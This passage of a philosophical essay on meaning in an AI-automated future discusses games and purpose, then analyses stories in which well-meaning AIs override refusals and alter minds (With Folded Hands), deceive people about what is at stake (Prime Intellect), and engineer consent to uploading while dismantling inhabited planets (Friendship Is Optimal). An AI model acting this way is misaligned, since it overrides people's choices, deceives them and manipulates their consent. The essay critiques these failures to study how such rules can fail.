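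The charge of selfishness is easier to answer. Danaher discusses the *hikikomori*, the roughly half a million young Japanese who have withdrawn from society into their homes. He doesn't recommend that life, and he argues that people without jobs would have more time for each other. He also says that withdrawing from work seems selfish now mainly because other people have to do the work instead. Some players would still chase fame, which could spoil games as money spoils crafts, but he points to the amateurs who play every week with no hope of fame.

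Yorke doubts that anyone today can understand what people in Suits's utopia would be playing. He rules out boxing, since nobody there can come to harm. He also rules out games that would become boring, including noughts and crosses, which has a known solution, and chess, which people would have endless time to study. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher answers that advanced medicine could repair a boxer's injuries and that people could move on to a new game whenever they had exhausted an old one. He adds that a machine's solution to a game might be too complicated for a human to use. That is true of people with ordinary minds, but people in a plastic utopia could enlarge their memories enough to use the solution.

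### What practice can give that an AI can't

Yorke's own comparison between games and experience machines comes close to the extra-step objection. One person assembles a kit car for fun, and another has the same experience in a machine. Only the first person ends up with a car. But if anyone can have a car just by wishing for one, Yorke thinks it is hard to say why using the machine would be worse.

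He supports this with the philosopher Thomas Hurka's remark that a process can have value apart from what it produces, but that seems to support the opposite conclusion. The first person went through the process of building a car, while the person in the machine only seemed to, and so missed any value the process has in itself. Danaher also draws on Hurka, in an essay for IEET, to argue that a life of games can be good.

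So Ann can really achieve something even though she chose the goal herself and didn't need to reach it. But that doesn't make the achievement worthwhile. The mathematician who counts blades of grass at Harvard could really finish counting a lawn. Difficulty isn't enough either, since she could make the count harder by doing it blindfolded.

Danaher's point about skill is weaker in a plastic utopia. Ann's ability to play the violin has value beyond the feeling it gives her, but she would have the same ability if the AI installed it. Only by practising could she have learned it herself and spent six years in lessons and rehearsals with other people. The AI could give her fond memories of a teacher, but the lessons would not have happened. Friendship is therefore a better reason to practise than skill, though she could also have made friends without a violin.

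Danaher's most persuasive reply is that people already take on invented challenges. Nobody needs swords made by hand anymore, so the blacksmiths who still make them are nearly playing a game. Astral Codex Ten makes a similar point about purpose in general, noting that most people today aren't changing society or pursuing a great mission. If their lives are worth living, then pursuing an invented goal can't make a life worthless.

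But hobbies are now only one part of people's lives. A woman who makes swords at weekends may work as a nurse during the week, and somebody probably depends on her wages, so her hobby doesn't have to supply all her reasons for getting up. Hammerton expects that some people would still be hurt by being redundant, however absorbing the challenges an AI designed for them.

### Evidence from losing work

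*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares 417 occupations using two estimates of how easily machines could take them over. In the 2013 estimates, the most automatable jobs tended to be less satisfying and meaningful. That pattern disappears in the 2023 estimates, which account for language models and include teaching and therapy among the exposed jobs. The estimates measure only exposure, but they support Danaher's suspicion that automation won't stop at drudgery.

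*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026) looks for evidence about life after automation among groups such as retirees, people who suddenly became rich and people who lost their jobs. It finds that day-to-day feelings often stay stable, but that involuntary job loss seriously harms life satisfaction, health and survival. This suggests that work gives people more than pleasant feelings, which counts against the claim that effort is only a means to pleasure. But people who lose a job usually lose money and status too, so it is hard to tell which loss causes the harm.

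Gregory Conti fears that AI will destroy the opportunities for achievement through which people develop their abilities. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) replies that Conti assumes machines will exhaust everything worth doing, and that AI may inspire ambitious people to do more. This reply is plausible while people and machines still have different strengths, but it doesn't answer the extra-step objection. That objection requires only that machines be able to do whatever Ann attempts faster and better, even if they haven't already done everything.

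### Four ways to get a purpose

Artificial purposes differ in how easily a person can abandon them, and so in how much they feel like a game. For example, Ann could get a reason to practise the violin in at least four ways.

| Source of the purpose | Example | Who can cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| A rule she may drop | She decides not to let the AI edit her brain | Ann, at any time |
| A binding commitment | She tells the AI to refuse her requests for six years | Nobody, until the time is up |
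| Another person's wish | Her daughter asks her to learn a piece for the wedding | Her daughter |
| An implanted desire | The AI gives her a passion for the violin | Whoever controls the AI |

The rule she may drop is the most fragile. After one bad evening in the third year, she might ask to be given the skill, and knowing that she could ask might spoil the practice even if she never did. But people do keep such rules. Most marathon runners keep going even though they could stop at any moment.

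A binding commitment removes that temptation. Astral Codex Ten suggests that climbers in Bostrom's zones without rescue might agree on a safe word beforehand, but then they would again have a rule they can drop. Ann's commitment is less dangerous than a climber's, but the AI would still have to hold her to her promise when she regrets it.

The best answer to the objection is the wish of Ann's daughter to hear her play. If Ann practises for her daughter's sake, she has a reason that isn't about her own feelings, and she might do it even if she hated every minute. But this depends on what the daughter wants. If she would be just as happy with a skill that the AI had installed, Ann still has a reason to play, but not to practise. Other wishes would exist only to create work, like a person's promise to be sad unless somebody climbs Everest. If technology kept that person sad, as Astral Codex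 Ten suggests it could, the climber would be relieving real misery, but it would have been created just to give someone a reason to climb.

### Peer and the table legs

Peer, the woodworker in Egan's *Permutation City*, is an extreme example of implanted desire. He is a human mind running as software, and at random intervals his exoself, a program that manages his mind, gives him a new passion. He has written more than three hundred comic operas and staged most of them with puppets. He has also spent 67 years studying the human brain and proved new theorems in group theory. He now makes table legs. He has finished 162,329 and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand.

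In *Complex Novelty*, Yudkowsky calls this passage "utterly horrifying". He might carve one table leg himself, if he could learn something from it. But he thinks that if Peer rewrites himself to love carving them, Peer might as well rewrite himself to love noughts and crosses, or to be a limbless, eyeless blob having orgasms on a pillow. He mainly objects that Peer learned nothing from the latest leg that he hadn't learned from the previous 162,328.

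Peer isn't quite wireheaded, because his satisfaction still depends on what he does, and he has 37,671 legs to go. But the exoself could have attached the same satisfaction to any task, so the extra-step objection fits him much better than it fits Ann. The legs are real, and after so many he must be very skilled, so some of the replies apply to him too, which shows how little they prove.

Some commenters defended him. One knew a mathematics professor who had made many bows and still enjoyed making them. Another argued that a craftsman can pursue the perfect table leg forever because he can never be certain that his work is perfect. That would give Peer something to learn, but in the passage he is looking forward to reaching a certain number of legs rather than to making a better one.

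Another defence is that Yudkowsky misreads the story by assuming Peer has run out of better things to do, when the exoself just happened to pick woodwork next. One of Peer's admirers adds that Peer thinks he has unlimited time and sees no value in repeating exactly the same experience, so choosing at random will eventually take him through every kind of fun. That may be a sensible way to spend eternity, but it doesn't make the years he spends making table legs any better.

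Yudkowsky discusses whether people could run out of worthwhile challenges. *Fun Theory*, an overview page on LessWrong, describes the worry that none would remain once machines met every need. Yudkowsky notes that a person solving their first Rubik's Cube learns general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone, and learns much less from a larger cube. But these ideas also help people solve harder problems, including some in group theory, so the supply of challenges might grow faster than people used it up.

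Yudkowsky's mathematical example is the Busy Beaver problem, which asks for the most steps a simple computing machine of a given size can take before it stops. For machines with one to four internal states, the answers are 1, 6, 21 and 107. For five states, he gave a figure of 47,176,870 in 2008, which was unproven at the time. No single method can find the answer for every size, which suggests that larger machines keep doing new things for people to understand. He calls this suggestive but not conclusive. Even a superintelligence couldn't have solved every case, but it would probably be so far ahead that people would only ever work on problems it had already solved. The commenter who raised the problem of true victory saw no reason to prefer an endless series of irrelevant mathematical problems to an endless series of table legs.

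Another commenter doubted that having children is a more natural challenge than making 200,000 table legs, since evolution just happened to select for having children. Nobody chose their most basic desires, so a desire can't be worthless just because something instilled it. It seems to matter more whether a new desire serves anything the person already cares about. Suppose Ann wants to play the violin at her daughter's wedding but can't stand practising, so she asks the AI to make her love the instrument. She already has a reason for the change, and her daughter will be there to hear her play.

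Peer has no such reason for making table legs. No mathematician in his world will ever know about his theorems, and although its other inhabitants once interested him, he now prefers to think about table legs. If an AI gave people passions only to keep them occupied, they would be in the same position as Peer. The AI would also have good reason to choose the passions that were easiest to satisfy.

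## Stories in which a benevolent AI gets it wrong

In *Permutation City*, Peer runs a program on himself that gives him his passions. In several other stories, a powerful, well-meaning helper decides how everybody will live. It does what its makers told it to, or what it believes is kind, and the result horrifies most of the characters. None of these helpers starts by putting electrodes in people's brains, so the stories are a good test of whether a rule against wireheading would be enough.

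### Keeping people out of harm's way

Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, published in Astounding Science Fiction (1947), is about small black robots called humanoids, whose Prime Directive is "To Serve and Obey, and Guard Men from Harm". They open an agency in a small town and offer every household a free trial. Underhill, who sells an older kind of robot, says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. A humanoid replies that this is impossible, because people no longer need to. Driving is too dangerous for human beings, so humanoids will soon drive every car, and nobody will need the police once every person is "completely supervised".

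Underhill once wanted to build power plants, and he likes working with his hands. Before the humanoids reach his house, he mends a screen door and whistles as he finishes. He will soon lose this sort of pleasure, because a hammer can hurt someone. According to a Kirkus review of a later edition of *The Humanoids*, the robots forbid anything dangerous, exciting or new.

Troynovant's *Perfect Servants* describes how the humanoids also operate on the brains of people who find their protection frustrating, removing the impulse to rebel and even the memory of rebelling. Sledge, who invented the humanoids and has spent decades trying to stop them, wakes from his operation cheerful. His contentment no longer depends on what happens to him, which is very close to wireheading.

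The Prime Directive mentions obedience but not liberty, and the humanoids stop obeying as soon as an order conflicts with somebody's safety. If Sledge had forbidden them to operate on people without consent, Underhill would have kept his brain intact but still spent his life sitting under guard. Requiring permission at the start might not have helped much either, since the humanoids expect the free trial to make most people glad to sign.

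Yudkowsky's laws about living by one's own strength would rule out the arrangement. CEV should also have ruled it out, because Underhill objects as soon as he hears the plan, so recognizing his refusal requires little extrapolation. An encyclopedia entry, *With Folded Hands*, quotes Williamson's fear, after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, that technology developed "with the best intentions" might have disastrous results. Even with good intentions, Sledge would have needed to ask other people what they wanted.

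### Granting every wish

Unlike the humanoids, which override people's wishes, the computer in Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* grants almost all of them. Its programmer, Lawrence, gives it the three laws that Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots. It must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey them unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself when doing so doesn't conflict with the first two laws. When it unexpectedly gains the power to rearrange matter, it moves humanity into a simulated world where nobody can die and people can have nearly anything they ask for.

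In his commentary *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, Williams blames the laws for dealing only with people's immediate desires. He thinks they might be adequate for a machine that only had to hold a convincing conversation, but not for one with godlike power. The laws also keep Lawrence from ordering the computer to undo the change, because that would expose people to harm again.

The laws don't account for people's need to have something at stake. Williams argues that happiness is a state but life is a process, and that finishing a task is enjoyable because it changes the person who does it. He had seen that enjoyment fade in casinos, where he knew blackjack players so skilled that the game bored them, even with a fortune changing hands every hour. After the adventure of winning their first million, they found winning the second a grind.

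Some people in the novel rewire themselves to be permanently happy. The computer has no reason to stop them, since they chose it, and Williams writes that they no longer really exist, though they still take up its memory. Neither the computer's obedience nor their own consent protects them. An AI that followed people's idealized desires might do better, because people who knew how dull getting every wish would become might ask for a world with limits. Zuckerberg's agents, which would serve whatever goals their users have, are closer to Lawrence's computer.

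Williams also doubts that a life can keep getting better forever, as Yudkowsky wants. He argues that immortal people who keep growing would eventually run out of room and sometimes have to shrink again, perhaps by gradually forgetting. They would find this unpleasant, so an AI that only granted wishes would probably never make them do it.

Lawrence and the novel's heroine, Caroline, eventually overload the computer and find themselves in an empty world, apparently mortal, where another day of life is worth working for. But Williams suggests that they may still be inside the simulation, and that the computer may be creating the hardship because it has learned not to rely on what people think they need. If so, it has worked out much of Fun Theory, but it is also deceiving them about whether anything is at stake, which Yudkowsky would reject.

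### One hundred and seven precautions

In Yudkowsky's *Failed Utopia #4-2* (2009), a careful programmer wishes for people to be happy and adds 107 precautions. The AI must not want to lie, arrange people's lives from outside or tamper with their minds. Then it becomes superintelligent in about three hours, sooner than he expected.

The AI concludes that men and women can make each other only somewhat happy. Making them happier together would require altering their minds, which it won't do. So it sends all the men to Mars and all the women somewhere else, and creates an ideal partner for each person. Stephen Grass wakes up on Mars with a younger body and no wedding ring, beside the most beautiful woman he has ever met. His wife and daughter are safe, but he won't see them for decades, and the AI predicts that his wife won't stay faithful that long. When he protests, it says it knows how people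 would have wanted it programmed, "but I was not programmed to care".

This world satisfies a surprising number of Yudkowsky's laws. Nobody ages, and people have to rebuild science and technology for themselves. Under one law, authors should change the environment before they change anybody's mind, and the AI follows it exactly. It breaks up Stephen's marriage because of a precaution meant to protect him. The laws don't include loyalty to the particular people he already loves.

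As a last precaution, the AI will die if 90% of humanity asks it to. The figure has reached 89.8% when Stephen makes his request. The AI soon vanishes, but Stephen is still on Mars. Under CEV's optional veto rule, his objection would have counted before the AI acted. A Last Judge who saw the plan might also have stopped it.

Many of the story's readers said they would prefer this world to the present one, mainly because it has no ageing. Yudkowsky wondered in the comments how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it, and suspected them of being contrary. Their preference is reasonable if the only alternative is to grow old and die, but the AI could have ended ageing and left Stephen at home with his family.

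Others pointed out that Stephen would soon be deliriously happy. One reader answered that a wirehead would say the same. Another thought the worst part was that the men and women would no longer want to reunite by the time they could build spacecraft, since hardly anyone can stay upset for twenty years. Stephen's future happiness is poor evidence that the AI helped him, because the AI designed his surroundings to make him happy.

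One reader tried to write a better wish by asking for a future in which he wouldn't regret having made the wish. Someone replied that the AI could remove his capacity for regret. He then explained that the AI should test each plan against what he would regret as he was now. This improves the wish a lot, but, like Ann's idealized self, a simulated man who could judge every possible future might be too different from the real one to speak for him.

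### An offer to end pain

The helpers in Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* (2009) are aliens rather than machines. The Super Happy People have abolished suffering among themselves and can't bear it in others. They meet a human ship and a third species, the Babyeaters, who eat most of their own children while the children are conscious and terrified. The Super Happies propose that the Babyeaters eat only young that aren't yet conscious, that humans lose the capacity for pain and take up the same custom, and that the Super Happies adopt some of the others' values in return.

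In one ending of Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide*, humanity accepts. In the other, the crew blow up a star to cut off the route to the rest of the human race, and 15 billion people die because they can't get away in time. According to the fan wiki All The Tropes (*Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*), preferring the first ending is a very common reaction, though Yudkowsky meant the second to be better. In his introduction to the story, he says it proved "widely popular and widely criticized".

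The bargain wouldn't reduce people to contentless pleasure. They would still have things to do, and their lives might resemble the ones Pearce hopes for. One of Yudkowsky's readers argued that it was dangerous anyway. If the Super Happies removed painful emotions, people would lose shame and guilt and might behave worse. The Super Happies would then have to remove aggression as well, and each repair would require another, until the result was more Super Happy than human. The reader thought more of humanity might survive if humans controlled the changes. The argument is good, but the story never shows any of this happening, so its readers understandably count 15 billion deaths as worse.

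The Super Happies ignore people's wish to decide what they become. But a rule against changing anyone without consent would also protect the Babyeaters, whom the human crew want to stop by force. If humans may use force to save alien children from agony, the Super Happies can use the same argument for saving human children from pain. Allowing intervention only when the suffering is bad enough doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to judge how bad is enough, and in the story the strongest species does. CEV's veto wouldn't help a weaker species unless the stronger one had agreed to respect it.

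### A fortune for a heater

The Super Happies could at least ask the humans what they wanted. In a fable in *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom describes a fortune left to a portable heater called ThermoRex. The money must be spent for the heater's own good, but the heater has no wishes to consult or extrapolate. Someone could keep it clean and working, though it is hard to see how that would benefit a heater.

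Giving ThermoRex a mind would make it possible to benefit it, but the mind's designer would also decide what it wanted. The designer could make it feel bliss whenever someone switched it on, and it would presumably never object. Consent can't prevent this, because nobody can consent until the mind exists, and CEV has no present self to start from. An objective list could at least give the designer a reason to make a mind capable of friendship and discovery. An AI that creates people also has to choose what they will want. Stephen's new partner on Mars was five minutes old when he met her, and the AI had designed her to want him.

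### Friendship and ponies

The AI in Iceman's *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012) also creates companions for people, but it is much harder to fault. A programmer called Hanna builds it to run an online game based on the children's cartoon *My Little Pony*. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, its one drive is "to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies". The AI, whose character in the game is Princess Celestia, learns to copy people's minds into the game, which destroys their brains. It can do this only to people who agree, and eventually almost everyone does. They live as ponies in worlds it designs around them.

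Celestia tries to satisfy people's values, and pleasure is only one of them. She gives hard problems to someone who loves them, for example. Readers discussing a sequel by Chatoyance considered whether the game should let players pause. One said her own copy wouldn't have a pause button, because she liked the danger of leaving her character unattended. Given how Celestia works in the story, she would probably have left the button out for that reader.

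| Helper | Does it ask people first? | Does it leave their minds alone? | Do they still have challenges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Yes, but it ignores a refusal | No | No |
| Prime Intellect | No | Yes, unless they ask | Few that matter |
| The AI with 107 precautions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Super Happy People | They negotiate, but won't take no for an answer | No | Yes |
| Celestia | Yes | Yes, unless they agree | Yes |

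The obvious complaint is that Hanna's instruction makes the AI satisfy people's values through ponies, whatever those values are. Suppose the best life Ann could have would score 100 points, and the best she could have as a pony would score 95. The AI will never offer her the better one. Still, she loses only 5%, far less than in Yudkowsky's warning that leaving out one value could ruin almost everything. The more serious problem is that nobody can change the instruction, so if people want something quite different in a million years, they will still have to get it as ponies.

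Ann's friends are a less obvious problem. The AI creates most of the ponies she meets, and designs them to suit her. They are conscious, unlike the characters in Yudkowsky's holodeck, so she is in love with someone real. But like Stephen on Mars, she has little reason to need other humans. The AI also adjusts her challenges to satisfy her as much as possible. If she tried less hard, it would presumably satisfy her about as much in another way, like the AI that tops up a man's savings to a million dollars. Her life could therefore meet Yudkowsky's laws on challenge, novelty and friendship but still fail the test he set in *Free to Optimize*.

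The AI treats beings outside the game much worse. It is supposed to satisfy human values, so it takes apart other planets, including inhabited ones, when it needs more material for its computers. Almost any of Hanna's colleagues would have objected if she had asked. But a procedure that consults only humanity, as CEV does, protects aliens only if people turn out to care about them enough.

### Consent obtained by persuasion

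Hanna included a consent rule, and the AI follows it. But TV Tropes observes that the AI understands psychology well enough to arrange events so that almost anyone would agree to upload, and gives the AI's manipulation of a character called Lars as the example.

Under this rule, the AI can ask Ann again the day after she says no, but a single yes is final because the AI then destroys her brain. If she has a 1% chance of agreeing each time, the chance that she agrees at least once in 500 requests is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The AI would need far fewer requests than that, because it can predict when to ask. If she would agree only on the worst evening of her life, it can wait for that evening or help bring it about.

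The AI can also change the options a person is choosing between. As people leave, those who stay watch civilization fall apart. Weijers found that more people would accept an experience machine if their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, and Celestia's offer becomes more attractive in the same way. In a continuation by another writer, summarized on TV Tropes' *Friendship Is Optimal* page, the AI recruits a former soldier to reach people who still haven't left. Persuading them doesn't require threats, and everything the AI tells them could be true.

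Chatoyance's sequel, *Caelum Est Conterrens* (roughly "heaven is terrifying"), follows Síofra, a middle-aged woman who loves the game and has to decide whether she can trust the AI with her mind. One reader found it unnerving that the game immediately pronounced Síofra's unusual name perfectly, while another thought games were supposed to do that sort of thing. The AI also tells Síofra to go to bed. In the discussion, Iceman accepted a criticism of his own story, saying he should have made the AI speak differently to different people.

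A considerate friend might also learn to pronounce Síofra's name and notice when she needed sleep, which makes this kind of persuasion hard to forbid. The same kindness helps Síofra and makes her more likely to say yes, and an AI that wanted only her agreement would behave in much the same way. It could lead nearly everyone to the same decision without lying, threats or brain surgery.

A stricter rule might count Ann's yes only if she would have given it on most of the occasions when the AI could have asked. CEV's measure of spread similarly treats someone who agrees 1% of the time as mostly saying no. The rule could also require that she would still agree after learning everything the AI had done to prepare her. That would expose crude manipulation, but a superintelligence could choose methods it knew she would forgive. Forbidding the AI to mention uploading might be simpler, but then someone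 who would gladly have uploaded might die without hearing that it was possible.

### Readers who would emigrate

Some readers think Celestia's offer is good. TV Tropes notes that others have had to explain to them that the story is supposed to be cosmic horror. A post called *my favorite depiction of utopia* includes it, along with *Failed Utopia #4-2*, in a list of "utopian (or utopia-adjacent) worlds" for people who hope to build a good future with AI. A post on a science-fiction forum, *Friendship is Optimal*, argues that the story's humans were absurdly lucky, given how badly such projects could go, because most people survive in recognizable form and have their values satisfied. The writer would still want tighter consent rules and some ethical constraints.

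These readers have a strong case. If Ann uploads, she gets an extremely long life with friends and interesting work, which makes her much better off than she is now on almost any theory of wellbeing. The main objections are about how the AI got her agreement, what it did to the aliens and how much control it keeps. If the universe had no aliens, and Ann had asked to upload on an ordinary day after years of thought, it would be hard to say the AI had wronged her. Yudkowsky could still object that she would never again steer her own life, but not everyone cares about that as much as he does.

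### What a story can prove

Readers can't settle the question from the story's ending, because Iceman chose it. He could have written a Celestia that respected a refusal, or one that quickly went mad. According to Kirkus Reviews, Williamson followed *With Folded Hands* with a more hopeful novel about the same robots and the same Prime Directive.

Writers also have reasons unrelated to AI for choosing bad outcomes. The post *how the ethisizer almost broke story* quotes Yudkowsky's essay *Serious Stories*, which notes that writing guides tell authors a story must contain conflict. He adds that every utopia so far has been, to some degree, "a place where you wouldn't actually want to live". In *Visualizing Utopia*, Holden Karnofsky writes that descriptions of utopia sound dull because they lack conflict, totalitarian because it is hard to describe people living in very different ways, and alien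 because so much has changed. A future that was excellent to live in could still have all these faults when described.

A reader's horror is weak evidence that an imagined future is bad. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky repeats the point behind his tolerant Last Judge, that even a good future would shock people today. Some of the discomfort people feel about living as ponies may be only that shock. A reader's enthusiasm is also weak evidence that the future is good, because it is easy to enjoy a few chapters about a place without wanting to live there forever, and because most people who comment on these stories are fans of *My Little Pony* or of Yudkowsky.

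Stories are more useful for finding out what a rule allows. One consistent example, even an unlikely one, is enough to show that a ban on tampering with minds doesn't protect a marriage. In *Failed Utopia #4-2*, the programmer wrote 107 precautions but forgot to forbid breaking up marriages. One reader doubted that anyone could do this, which is a fair criticism of the plot. But even if the programmer had remembered marriage, the AI could still have separated Stephen from his daughter.
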